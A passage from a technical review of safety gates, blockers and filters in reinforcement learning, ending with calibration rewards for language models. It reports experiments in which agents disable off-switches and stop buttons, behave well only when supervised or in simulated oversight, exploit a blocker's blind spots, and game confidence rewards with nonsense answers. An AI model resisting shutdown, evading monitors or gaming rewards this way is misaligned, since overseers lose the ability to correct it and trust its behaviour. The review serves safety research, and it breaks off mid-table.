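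They also prove that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa converge to the values of the environment without interventions, as long as the robot keeps trying every action in every situation. Empirical Sarsa converges if a stable solution exists, but sometimes none does. In their counterexample, an action looks best until the policy chooses it with certainty, at which point the supervisor replaces it with a much worse one.

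The proviso is a problem for a safety gate because the robot must sometimes carry out the actions the gate is meant to block. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the probability of interruption approach 1 only gradually. One of their schedules sets it to at most 1 − c/log t at step t, with c between 0 and 1. With c = 1, a gate on this schedule would still let through about 7% of the actions it flags after a million steps. A smaller c blocks more of them but gives the robot less experience to learn from. Letting flagged actions through may be acceptable in a simulator, but not beside a real staircase. If the gate blocks every action it flags, the proof no longer applies, and the estimate for a blocked action depends on its starting value or on guesses from similar situations.

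### Supervision by simulation

Langlois and Everitt tested the four learners in an environment called Simulation-Oversight. The learner first chooses between a simulated task and a real one, and 10% of the time it gets the other one. In either task it can complete the work as intended or exploit a flaw in the reward. Completing the work earns 0 in the simulated task and 2 in the real task, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 and 3. If the learner reaches the real task, a supervisor first runs its policy on the simulated task. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the learner receives a penalty of 3.

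Each learner trained 100 times for 10⁷ steps, and all 100 runs ended in the same choices. The average rewards below follow from the environment's rules, including the 10% of switched tasks.

| Learner | Task chosen | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 |
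| Evolution strategy | Real | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |

An honest policy that chose the real task and completed the work would average 1.8. Because of how the code broke ties, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa started with that policy, but they then learned one that earned far less. Their targets don't account for the supervisor, and without the supervisor, exploiting the real task would have been worth 3.

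The evolution strategy found the policy with the highest reward, which behaves well in simulation but exploits the flaw in reality. The strategy also needed orders of magnitude more training data than the other algorithms. Langlois and Everitt suggest that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite their low reward, because constant interventions make the flaw obvious to the supervisor, whereas the evolution strategy fails silently.

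### Ignoring the switch and ignoring the damage

Two small grid tasks from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) illustrate a drawback of insensitivity to interventions. In the off-switch task, the robot must pass a cell where, half the time, a supervisor stops it for the rest of the episode. The robot can disable the switch by making a detour to a button. In the whisky task, a flask on the way to the goal gives a small bonus, but after drinking it the robot acts at random most of the time.

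In Langlois and Everitt's versions of these tasks, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the off-switch alone but drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy disabled the switch but avoided the whisky. Q-learning drinks because it estimates the flask's value as if the agent could walk straight to the goal afterwards. A robot that ignores interventions would also ignore the risk of damaging its motors, since motor damage and a supervisor's intervention both make the executed action differ from the chosen one. Virtual Sarsa's off-switch result is a little less certain than the others because individual runs fluctuated between strategies during training.

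Leike and colleagues had suspected that off-policy algorithms, which can learn about one policy while following another, ignore interventions, and that on-policy algorithms, which learn about the policy they follow, do not. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample because it is on-policy and still ignores interventions.

Whether an algorithm ignores the gate or exploits it can also depend on which action the software records. Leike and colleagues found that Rainbow, an elaborate form of Q-learning, ignored the off-switch only after they changed their code to update on the action the robot executed instead of the one it proposed. In the yard example, recording the proposed action would assign the 2.8 to the fast crossing. Q-learning would then prefer the slow crossing, valued at 9, and so exploit the gate instead of ignoring it.

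Langlois and Everitt point out that a designer can deliberately choose which action to record. Recording the proposed action makes Q-learning treat the whisky's effect as part of the environment and learn to avoid the flask. Recording the executed action makes it ignore the off-switch. However, the designer has to know in advance which changes to the action are supervision and which are damage. The method also works only if the change depends on the policy's choice in the current situation, so it would not work for a supervisor who tests the policy elsewhere, as in Simulation-Oversight.

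Changing the source of the reward can also remove the incentive. In *Parenting* (2019), a robot learned the off-switch task from a simulated "parent" who chose between clips of its behaviour and never favoured one in which it avoided interruption. After 50 queries, the robot's preferred policy did not press the purple button that prevents interruption in any of 100 trials. The robot lost no reward when an episode ended early, so V_H was no lower than V_A. This solution depends on the parent recognising avoidance, which is easy when the robot has to press a button and harder when it only has to slow down.

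### A stop button during training and after it

*Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) makes a comparison similar to that between a gate in training and one that appears only at deployment. A simulated robot earned 10 points for each step in a blue cell and lost 1 point for each step elsewhere. A simulated person walked around the grid and sometimes pressed a stop button, which sent the robot away from the blue cell. The robot could walk to the button and disable it. Training lasted 10,000 episodes of 1,000 steps.

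| Use of the button | Reward per episode | Robot's response |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 9,967 | Stays in the blue cell |
| Only after training | 5,655 | Never disables the button |
| During training | 9,945 | Disables the button, then goes to the blue cell |

The scoring rule implies that disabling the button takes only two extra steps and loses the robot 22 points, while the interruptions lose it 4,312. A robot that met the button only after training could have avoided almost all of that loss, but its training had given it no reason to try. This supports keeping a gate out of training, at least for a policy that stops learning at deployment. A policy that kept learning would gradually move from the second row to the third.

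The robot in the third row used Q-learning, which Orseau and Armstrong had proved safely interruptible, so the result seems to contradict theirs. In their proof, an interruption replaces the robot's action. Riedl and Harrison's button was probably part of the environment as far as the learning algorithm was concerned, and moved the robot away from the blue cell whatever action it chose. If so, Q-learning was no longer safely interruptible because of how the designers represented the hand-over.

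Riedl and Harrison also considered giving the robot extra reward for each interruption to make up for the reward it lost. The right amount is difficult to compute, and it has to be added in the right states. If it is too small, the robot still has an incentive to disable the button, and if it is too large, the robot would have a reason to seek interruptions.

Their own solution redirects the robot's sensors and commands to a simulation when someone presses the button, so the learner continues to earn simulated reward while a person moves the real machine. The learner is reconnected to the real machine only after a frozen copy of the policy has returned it to a state with the highest reward seen so far. The robot earned a reward of 9,967 by its own count and never disabled the button, although the machine spent 263 steps away from the blue cell or returning to it.

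When Riedl and Harrison handed control back immediately, the robot still left the button alone in the original layout. When they moved the button to a different cell and gave no penalty for steps outside the blue cell, the robot disabled the button every time. The walk back to work was apparently enough to restore its incentive to do so. A copy of a grid is also far easier to build than a convincing copy of a hospital ward.

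### Which case language models resemble

Developers often train language models with policy-gradient methods, which make actions more likely if they led to above-average reward. Judging from how they work, these methods probably come closest to black-box maximisation, and the grid tasks offer some support for this. Leike and colleagues describe policy gradients as not safely interruptible without modification, and the policy-gradient learner they tested, A2C, learned to disable the off-switch. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that search directly for a policy can easily be made safe.

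*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) used GRPO, a common method of this kind. GRPO samples several attempts from the same starting point, rewards each attempt as a whole and compares it with the rest of the group, without learning a separate estimate of value. Suppose a model makes four attempts at a task with a gate in place. Two trigger the gate and receive a reward of 0, and two finish without triggering it and receive 1. Training then makes everything in the two rewarded attempts more likely, including any phrasing that happened to lower the uncertainty score.

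This reasoning assumes that the update credits the text the model proposed. If it credits the text finally used, including the expert's, the model would partly learn to imitate the expert. Langlois and Everitt also found that a policy gradient can fail to reach the highest reward. In a test with three actions, the supervisor favoured whichever actions the policy made unlikely. REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, ended with an average reward of −0.54, compared with −0.46 for Q-learning and 0.55 for the evolution strategy. Langlois and Everitt leave a precise account of REINFORCE's behaviour to future work.

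Çağatan and Zhao tested language models on a text version of the off-switch task but did not train them on it, so the results do not show how a model would adapt to interruptions. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored well on accepting interruption because it mistook the interruption cell for an item to collect. It walked into the cell and concluded after the shutdown that it had picked the item up.

They did train smaller models on a related task. Reaching the goal earns 50 minus the number of steps taken, and taking a shortcut incurs a penalty of 30 only when a supervisor is present, which is half the time. A hidden safety score applies the penalty every time the model takes the shortcut. After training, a model with 14 billion parameters earned a reward of about 40 and a safety score of about 25. A model that always took the shortcut would average a reward of less than 35, so this model must have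 avoided it in most supervised episodes. The gap of about 15 between its two scores is what we would expect if it took the shortcut whenever the supervisor was absent.

A model with 7 billion parameters ended at about 25 and 10 in two of three runs, which is consistent with it taking the shortcut whether or not it was supervised. The larger model seems to have learned when the penalty applied, as a black-box maximiser would. But its training stopped before it fully converged, and a visible supervisor is much easier to learn about than a threshold on a hidden uncertainty score.

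## Training a policy through a blocker or safety filter

Training a policy through a blocker or safety filter has worked well when the safeguard detected nearly every dangerous action, or when the policy had nothing to gain from the safeguard's mistakes. It has worked badly when getting past the safeguard earned the policy extra reward. An early experiment with Atari games produced both outcomes.

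### The Road Runner blocker

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, wanted agents to learn three games without ever causing a catastrophe, which they defined separately for each game. For the first four and a half hours, a person watched the agent play, blocked any catastrophic action and substituted a safe one. A small neural network, the Blocker, then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over for another 12 to 24 hours. The agent also received a penalty for each blocked action. The Blocker filtered the agent's actions during training, but it recognised danger from labelled examples and did not measure uncertainty.

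In Pong and Space Invaders, the Blocker prevented every catastrophe, and the agents still learned to play well. A catastrophe in Pong meant that the paddle came too close to the bottom of the screen. The same Blocker even stopped an agent that had previously earned rewards for going there.

Road Runner was harder. The player runs from a coyote, and the catastrophe was losing a life on level 1. The agent had an incentive to die at the right moment, because the game then repeats part of level 1, where the agent scores more than on level 2. The Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, and deaths were rare at first. After about 16 million frames, however, the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The Blocker presumably misjudged this position because it looked unlike its training examples. Deaths then rose almost to the level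 of an agent with no oversight.

| Oversight | Average deaths per frame | Frames per death |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.005 | 200 |
| First Blocker | 0.002 | 500 |
| Blocker retrained on corrected labels | 0.0001 | 10,000 |

Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the Blocker's 20,000 training frames, then retrained it. This reduced the death rate by a factor of 20, which suggests that wrong labels caused much of the failure. It is less clear whether the second Blocker would have kept working in a longer run, since the first would probably also have passed a test at 10 million frames.

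### What a perfect filter guarantees

A safety filter replaces any proposed action that could lead to a failure, now or later. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that training through an ideal filter does not reduce final performance.

Their definitions start from a set of failure states, such as a car touching a wall. Ω* is the largest set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever. A car that is too close to the wall to brake is already outside Ω*, even though it hasn't hit anything. Within Ω*, an action is safe if it is certain to keep the system in Ω*. A filter φ turns the proposed action a into the executed action φ(s,a), and it is perfect if two conditions hold in every state in Ω*:

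- φ(s,a) is safe, whatever the policy proposes.
- φ(s,a) = a whenever a is already safe.

The second condition makes the filter "least restrictive", since it never interferes without need. The filtered decision process then treats the filter as part of the environment:

P_φ(s′ | s,a) = P(s′ | s, φ(s,a)) and r_φ(s,a) = r(s, φ(s,a)),

where P gives the probability of each next state s′. Theorem 1 assumes that a perfect filter exists, that every episode starts in Ω*, that rewards are bounded, and that the environment and the filter stay the same throughout. It has three parts:

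1. The system never leaves Ω* during training, whichever learning algorithm the designer uses.
2. An algorithm that converges on ordinary decision processes of this kind also converges on the filtered one.
3. If a policy's return is within ε of the best possible in the filtered process, then the policy and filter together are within ε of the best return that any safe policy can achieve.

The third part holds because every executed action is safe and the filter leaves the actions of every safe policy unchanged. The best return in the filtered process is therefore the best return a safe policy can achieve.

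An uncertainty gate violates both conditions on the filter. It lets harmful actions through when their uncertainty score is mistakenly low, and it replaces safe actions that are merely unfamiliar. Suppose the delivery robot can take the corridor for a reward of 7, a footpath for 8 or a slow route across the yard for 9. The footpath is safe but missing from the data, so its uncertainty score is high. The yard is dangerous, but its score is mistakenly low. A perfect filter would block the yard, and the robot would learn to take the footpath. An uncertainty gate blocks the footpath and leaves the yard open, so the policy that earns the most reward under the gate crosses the yard.

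The second part of the theorem requires the filter to stay fixed, but not to be perfect. With a fixed but flawed filter, a good learning algorithm therefore converges on the yard as reliably as it would have converged on the footpath, unless its update rule ignores interventions. If the designer refits the score during training, the process keeps changing and the convergence guarantee no longer applies.

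Oh and colleagues tested the theory with a simulated car on two tasks from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark. In one, the car drives to a goal without hitting pillars or a wall. In the other, it earns reward for driving fast around a circle inside a walled square. They built two filters:

- The rollout filter simulates the proposed action followed by a fallback policy, and allows the action only if the car can still reach a known safe state, such as a standstill.
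- The value filter relies on a neural network's estimate of whether the car is safe.

With the rollout filter, the car committed no violations on either task in five training runs. With the value filter, it committed some, but fewer than with either of two unfiltered methods. Final returns with both filters matched or exceeded those of the unfiltered methods. On the circle task, the rollout filter also sped up learning and gave the highest return, perhaps because the car spent less time exploring collisions.

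The perfect record depends on an accurate simulator and on a vehicle that is safe once it stops, and a robot on unfamiliar ground may have neither. The value filter is more like an uncertainty gate because it makes mistakes, and the results with it are encouraging. But neither task rewards a collision, so training gave the car much less incentive to find the filter's mistakes than it gave the Road Runner agent.

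### Penalising corrections

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, studied three changes to training, separately and together:

- The filter corrects the policy's actions during training as well as afterwards.
- The reward includes a penalty for corrections, r − α‖a − φ(s,a)‖², which grows with the square of the change that the filter makes.
- Each episode starts in a state from which the filter can find a safe path.

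With α = 1, a correction of size 0.5 reduces the reward by 0.25, out of a maximum of 1 per step.

They trained a simulated drone to fly a figure-eight in five seconds, with a maximum return of 250. The permitted area was slightly smaller than the figure-eight, so perfect tracking would have broken the limits. Their filter used a model of the drone's physics to plan 20 steps ahead. The policies in the first two rows below trained without the filter and had it added only at deployment. The policies in the last three rows trained with all three changes.

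| Training | Training steps that broke a limit | Return with filter | Return without filter | Jerkiness with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 82.8% | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 |
| No filter, penalty of 0.1 per violation | 67.0% | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 |
| Filter, α = 1 | 0.22% | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 |
| Filter, α = 10 | 0.22% | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 |
| Filter, α = 100 | 0.22% | 202.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 |

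The largest benefit was safety during training. The few remaining violations occurred because Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues let the filter relax its limits slightly when it could not otherwise find a solution. With filtering and safe starting states combined, the drone also reached 80% of its final return ten times faster than with standard training, and passed a return of 200 with 2.5 times fewer interactions. Each step took about five times as long to compute, so needing fewer interactions helps most when they are slow or expensive.

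The last column measures how abruptly the drone's commands changed. A policy that doesn't account for its filter may keep proposing unsafe actions that the filter then corrects, making the drone jerk back and forth, which engineers call chattering. Training with the filter and α = 1 reduced jerkiness from 16.4 to 7.5, and larger penalties reduced it further. But training without the filter and with a small penalty for violations reduced it to 4.7. That policy's return was only 3.8 points below that of the best policy trained with the filter, a small difference compared with standard deviations of about 14. For a drone that trains in a simulator, where violations are harmless, the case for filtering during training is therefore weaker than it appears from the first column.

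Results on a physical drone were similar. After training in simulation with all three changes and α = 1, the drone's return was 316.1 out of 375, compared with 263.5 after standard training and 311.7 after training with a violation penalty of 1.

A correction penalty makes the reward depend on the filter's output, much as r − λu makes it depend on an uncertainty score. A policy avoids corrections mainly by proposing safe actions if the filter uses an accurate physics model, but if the filter uses an uncertainty score, the policy can also avoid them by moving to states where the score is wrongly low. The penalty increases the incentive to do this. The Road Runner agent had the same incentive because it was penalised for deaths the blocker prevented but not for those it missed. Unlike r − λu, a correction penalty gives the policy no reason to lower a score that is already below the threshold,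 because the penalty there is already zero.

### Learning to cooperate with a filter

*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) provides stronger evidence that a policy can benefit from training with its filter. Wu, Yang and colleagues trained four-legged robots to play a touchdown game in which two robots start at opposite ends of a small field and race to each other's line. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision.

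Wu and colleagues first trained a filter against a simulated opponent that tried to make the robot fail. They then trained the playing policies with the filter switched on, without penalising them when it corrected their actions. For comparison, they trained robots with four other methods, which penalised violations, limited them or ended the game when one occurred. They tested these robots both as trained and with the same filter added at deployment.

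The robots that had trained with the filter won 76.5% of their games and avoided violations in 90.0%. Adding the filter to the other robots only at deployment raised their share of games without violations by up to 22.4 percentage points, but changed their win rates by at most 7.4 points. None of these other robots won more than 56% of their games, with or without the filter.

Adding the filter after training hurt performance more in a second version of the game, with one attacker and one defender. Three of the four methods won less often with the filter. The strongest method's win rate fell from 68.1% to 46.0%, and its safe rate did not improve. Wu and colleagues explain that these policies never learned to work with the filter, so they kept proposing actions that it overrode. Leaving a safety filter out of training can therefore make a policy perform worse once the filter is added, at least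 in a fast game where each override gives the opponent an opening.

The filter-trained robot also faced a human opponent, though in only ten trials per role. It succeeded in 70% of trials in each role, and avoided violations in 80% as attacker and 90% as defender.

A policy trained with a filter learns to propose actions that the filter leaves alone, whether it cooperates with the filter or exploits its mistakes. Safe rates help distinguish the two, because a policy that exploits those mistakes should commit more violations than policies given the filter only at deployment. In the first game, the policy trained with the filter had a safe rate of 90.0%, compared with 84.3% to 91.5% for the others, so there is little sign of exploitation.

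The rules of the game probably explain much of this. A violation loses the game, so a mistake by the filter doesn't help the policy, whereas an undetected death in Road Runner earned extra points. Training behind an imperfect gate therefore seems much safer when the reward already counts the harm. But designers often want a gate for harms that the reward leaves out, and the Road Runner result is more relevant to those cases. Wu and colleagues extend the theorem about perfect filters to two-player games, but leave guarantees for imperfect filters as an open problem.

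### Dependence on the gate

A policy trained with a blocker or safety filter may be unsafe without it. When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues switched off the drone's filter, the return of the policy trained with α = 1 fell from 214.1 to 31.2. The filter had corrected this policy's dangerous proposals throughout training, so the policy never experienced their consequences. With α = 10, the average return did not fall, but its standard deviation rose from 14 to 50. A larger correction penalty can reduce dependence on the filter, but every policy in the study broke some limits once the filter was off.

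A policy can still depend on its Blocker after it has mastered its task. In Pong, the trained agent still attempted a catastrophe about once in 80 episodes, and the Blocker had to stop it each time. Saunders and colleagues traced this to forgetting. As training continued, the agent's probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. The attempts stopped only when they froze the network and made it always choose its most probable action. An agent that seems safe without its Blocker at one point in training may therefore need it again later.

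In another experiment, a person at first blocked all of the agent's catastrophes. After the blocking ended, the agent received only a large penalty for each catastrophe. Catastrophes became rare but never stopped.

A more gradual withdrawal worked well for a language model. Song, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *EAPO*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems and let it consult copies of a larger model. At training step s, an expert's reply reached the model with probability 1/s, so 10% of replies got through at step 10 and 1% at step 100. In the final tests the model worked alone. Its average scores on three sets of competition problems were:

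| Help during training | Average score when working alone |
|---|---|
| None | 59.16 |
| Fixed 2% of replies, same total help as 1/s | 59.65 |
| Fast withdrawal, 1/s² | 59.76 |
| Slow withdrawal, 1/√s | 62.82 |
| Withdrawal at 1/s | 64.07 |

The fixed rate provided the same total help as the 1/s schedule but improved very little on training without experts. Help was evidently most useful early on, as long as it did not disappear too fast.

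The result may not transfer directly to safety gates. Song and colleagues' model chose when to consult an expert, so no uncertainty threshold forced a hand-over, and a wrong answer in mathematics training harms nobody. Removing a robot's gate exposes it to the dangers the gate was meant to prevent, so a designer would have to do this in a simulator. The designer would also want to restore the gate at deployment. A final phase of training without the gate would remove the incentive to evade it, but evasive habits that don't reduce reward might remain. *EAPO* has no gate to restore, so it does not test whether they would.

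### Labels only where the gate fires

A gate in training can also determine which data the policy learns from. This is clearest in imitation learning, where a policy learns to copy an expert. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains DAgger, a standard method in which the policy acts, the expert labels every state the policy visits with the correct action, and the policy retrains on all the labels collected so far. Labelling every state takes a lot of the expert's time, so in gated versions the expert labels only states where the uncertainty score is high.

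With this rule, blind spots tend to persist. If the policy is confident and wrong, the gate stays closed and the expert provides no label, so the next round of training contains nothing to correct the mistake unless labels from similar states happen to help. Suppose a policy makes 100 different mistakes and the gate catches 90. The expert's labels eventually correct those 90, and the other 10 remain. The policy is now much better, with no more silent failures than before, but the share of its mistakes that the gate catches has fallen from 90% to zero. Training with an uncertainty penalty also leaves the mistakes that the score misses, but here this happens even though the policy isn't rewarded for low uncertainty.

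Requesting some labels at random is a simple remedy. Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues (2025), in *ASkDAgger*, do this in a system that shows the teacher the robot's planned action before the robot carries it out. The teacher approves the plan or demonstrates a better one. If the gate alone catches a share σ of the policy's failures, and the system also asks at random with probability p, the total share caught is on average

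σ + p(1 − σ).

With p = 0.2, the gate needs to catch only 87.5% of failures for the whole system to catch 90%. More importantly, a mistake that the gate never catches has a 20% chance of being labeled each time it occurs. The chance of at least one label in ten occurrences is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. But the robot makes the mistake four times on average before the first label. Random requests therefore help the policy learn from its blind spots much more than they protect people from those mistakes in the meantime.

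The random labels also help to set the threshold. Luijkx and colleagues fit a curve that relates the uncertainty score to the probability of failure, use it to estimate whether unchecked actions were failures, and adjust the threshold to reach a chosen catch rate. They first tested this on recognising handwritten digits, where the true answers were available. With 10% random requests, the system tracked all nine target rates from 10% to 90%. In simulated robot-arm tasks with 20% random requests, it maintained its target of 90%.

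These rates are averages over all failures, so a system can reach 90% while missing every failure of one kind, as long as that kind is rare enough. Luijkx and colleagues partly address this by replaying confident mistakes more often than other examples when the policy retrains. That helps only after a request has revealed the mistake.

*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) instead lets a person decide when to step in, in this case for autonomous driving. The person can correct mistakes that the policy makes confidently and an uncertainty score would miss, but has to watch the whole time. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, notes that adding corrections to the training data helps only if they are accurate and cover the relevant failures. This applies to both human and automatic gates.

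Even constant human attention becomes less informative as the policy improves, because dangerous examples become rare. Saunders and colleagues estimate the labelling time needed to train a Blocker as

time per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

In Pong, each label took 0.8 seconds and a catastrophe occurred once in 166 observations, so collecting the 120 catastrophes the Blocker needed took about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, they occurred about once in 100,000 observations, and collecting 120 would have taken about 110 days. Saunders and colleagues therefore suggest using agents that explore aggressively or deliberately seek out catastrophes early in training. For an uncertainty gate, the equivalent would be to search for confident mistakes before the policy stops making the obvious ones.

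## Rewarding accurate confidence instead of low uncertainty

A language model can supply its own uncertainty score by stating, with each answer, the probability that the answer is right. A gate can then hand the question to an expert whenever that probability is low. If training rewards high confidence, the model learns to state certainty on every question, and the gate never hands one over. Rewarding accurate confidence instead gives the model an incentive to state low confidence when its answer is likely to be wrong, at least where someone can check the answers.

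### Certainty and accuracy

Let c be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, let p be the probability that it is right, and let q be the confidence that the model states. The stated uncertainty is 1 − q, so an uncertainty penalty with λ = 1 gives the reward c − (1 − q). The average reward is p + q − 1, which is highest at q = 1 whatever the value of p. The model can lower this penalty just by stating a higher number, whereas a policy penalised using an ensemble's uncertainty score has to find behaviour on which the networks agree.

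Now suppose the reward is c − (q − c)². The squared term is the Brier score, which measures how far the stated confidence was from the outcome. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q², so the average reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)².

The last term is zero only when q = p, which makes the average reward p². For a question the model answers correctly 60% of the time, the two rewards compare as follows.

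| Stated confidence q | Average of c − (1 − q) | Average of c − (q − c)² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Statisticians call a score proper if its average is best when the stated probability equals the true one.

### Answers that are certain to be wrong

Because p² grows with p, the combined reward also favours the answer most likely to be right. The Brier score alone can favour a wrong answer. At p = 0.6, an accurately stated confidence gets an average Brier reward of −0.24, while an answer that is certain to be wrong gets the maximum of 0 if its stated confidence is 0. A model trained on calibration alone could therefore learn to give nonsense answers and state no confidence in them.

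Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, worked out when a bonus for being right prevents this. Write S(q,c) for the scoring penalty and b for the bonus. The model never gains by choosing a less likely answer if

S(p,1) − S(p,0) ≤ b for every p.

For the Brier score, the left side is 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1, so a bonus of 1 is only just enough. If the designer doubles the weight on the Brier score to encourage better calibration, the best average reward becomes 2p² − p, which is negative when p is between 0 and one half. On these hard questions, a nonsense answer then earns more than a real attempt.

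The logarithmic score, another common proper score, fails however large the bonus is, because its penalty for a right answer grows without limit as q approaches 0. With a bonus of 1, a real attempt at p = 0.6 earns −0.07 on average, while nonsense earns 0. At this bonus, the model earns more from nonsense than from a real attempt whenever its chance of being right is below about 65%.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. They report that it appeared on some questions in practical datasets when the reward allowed it, and that rewards designed to exclude it resisted it. With a gate in place, such answers would cause needless hand-overs rather than silent failures, because the model gives each one a confidence near 0.

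### Rewarding a hand-over

A designer can also reward a model for deciding well whether to answer, without asking it to state its confidence as a number. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that ordinary grading teaches models to guess. If a right answer earns 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, abstaining is never the best choice, however small the chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". In one of their examples, a model asked for a person's birthday, and told to answer only if it knew, gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

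Their alternative gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, with the threshold t written into the question. Answering then earns on average

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.2 by answering, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2. If abstaining passes the question to an expert, this is a hand-over rule that the model learns for itself.

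Kalai and colleagues propose the rule mainly for benchmarks and report no training experiment with it. They want t stated openly because one model can then do well at every threshold, whereas with a hidden t it has to compromise between them. Varying t also lets evaluators check whether a model answers only when it is likely enough to be right. If a model answers many questions at t = 0.9 and gets a third of them wrong, it is answering some questions on which its chance of being right is below 0.9.

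The Brier reward is an average over such exams. Suppose the model's stated confidence is q, the examiner then draws a random threshold t, and the answer counts only if q is above t. If the examiner draws low thresholds more often than high ones, with density 2(1 − t), a right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² on average and a wrong one earns −q². These are the values of the Brier reward, c − (q − c)², for c = 1 and c = 0. Tan and colleagues prove more generally that any weighting of the thresholds gives a reward under which accurate confidence and a best attempt are both optimal. They also prove that every such reward arises this way, apart from fixed amounts added for right and wrong answers.

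When all thresholds are equally likely, high ones count for more than in the Brier reward, so overstated confidence is penalized more than understated confidence. At p = 0.6, stating 0.8 lowers the average reward by 0.077, and stating 0.4 lowers it by 0.038. The Brier reward falls by 0.04 in both cases. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, rewards that penalize overstatement more tended to push models towards underconfidence. If a designer adds a gate to such a model, it will make more needless calls but fail silently less often.

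### What calibration rewards achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, with the reward c − (q − c)², a method they called RLCR. The model reasoned, answered, wrote an analysis of its uncertainty and then stated a confidence. The 20,000 training questions came from HotpotQA, where an answer combines facts from two paragraphs mixed with irrelevant ones. They removed one of the two paragraphs in a third of the questions and both in another third, so the model would often lack the information it needed.

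The table below gives two measures of confidence. Calibration error is the average gap, across groups of answers with similar confidence, between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. Ranking is the chance that a random right answer has a higher confidence than a random wrong one, and guessing would score 0.5. The last two columns are averages over six other sets of questions.

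| Training and source of confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error | Ranking | Calibration error, new tasks | Ranking, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training, stated | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only, stated | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, probability of the answer's words | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Correctness only, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
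| RLCR, stated | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After training on correctness alone, the model's stated confidence was useless for a gate because it separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. RLCR fixed this and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Most of the improvement came from the reward. When Damani and colleagues only prompted the correctness-trained model to analyse its doubts, its calibration error fell from 0.37 to just 0.34.

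The table is less favourable to RLCR if the goal is a gate, because a gate depends more on how confidence ranks answers than on its level. On HotpotQA, the probabilities that the correctness-trained model gave to the words of its answers ranked answers slightly better than RLCR did, although nobody had trained them for this. On mathematics problems, a separate classifier fitted after training ranked answers better than RLCR's stated confidence (0.78 against 0.67). RLCR caught up when a short phase of imitation preceded it, but that version lost accuracy on other tasks. RLCR's clearest advantage is on new tasks, where it ranked answers better than the classifier after both kinds of training.

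Calibration carried over less well. An error of 0.21 on new tasks is large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted one another. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) shows the difference between level and ranking more clearly. Training with a Brier reward did not improve calibration on school mathematics, which was outside the training domain. The calibration error was 33.3%, compared with 32.2% for the untrained model, but the ranking score rose from 0.54 to 0.67. A threshold chosen on the old questions would have failed on the new ones, but one refitted on a sample of the new questions could have used the improved ranking. A reward with targets based on the entropy, or spread, of the model's predictions reduced the calibration error to 3.2% with almost the same ranking.

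Other work supports the main result but also complicates it. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), calibration training cut calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049 while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. Most of the remaining mistakes had low confidence, so a gate could have caught them. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) finds that combined rewards trade accuracy against calibration, and traces this to conflicting updates to the network. This is consistent with Damani and colleagues' theorem, which describes the best possible policy, because a network of limited size may never reach that policy. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the same combined reward but also uses confidence stated during the reasoning.

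### Training towards self-certainty

Some researchers have deliberately rewarded certainty so that they can train models without correct answers. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Intuitor, whose only reward is "self-certainty", which doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. At each word, the model gives a probability to every possible next word. Self-certainty measures how far these probabilities are from being equal, averaged over the answer. It is zero when every word is equally likely and grows as the model concentrates probability on a few.

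It worked surprisingly well. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems, comparing seven attempts at each.

| Training | School mathematics | Harder mathematics | Programming |
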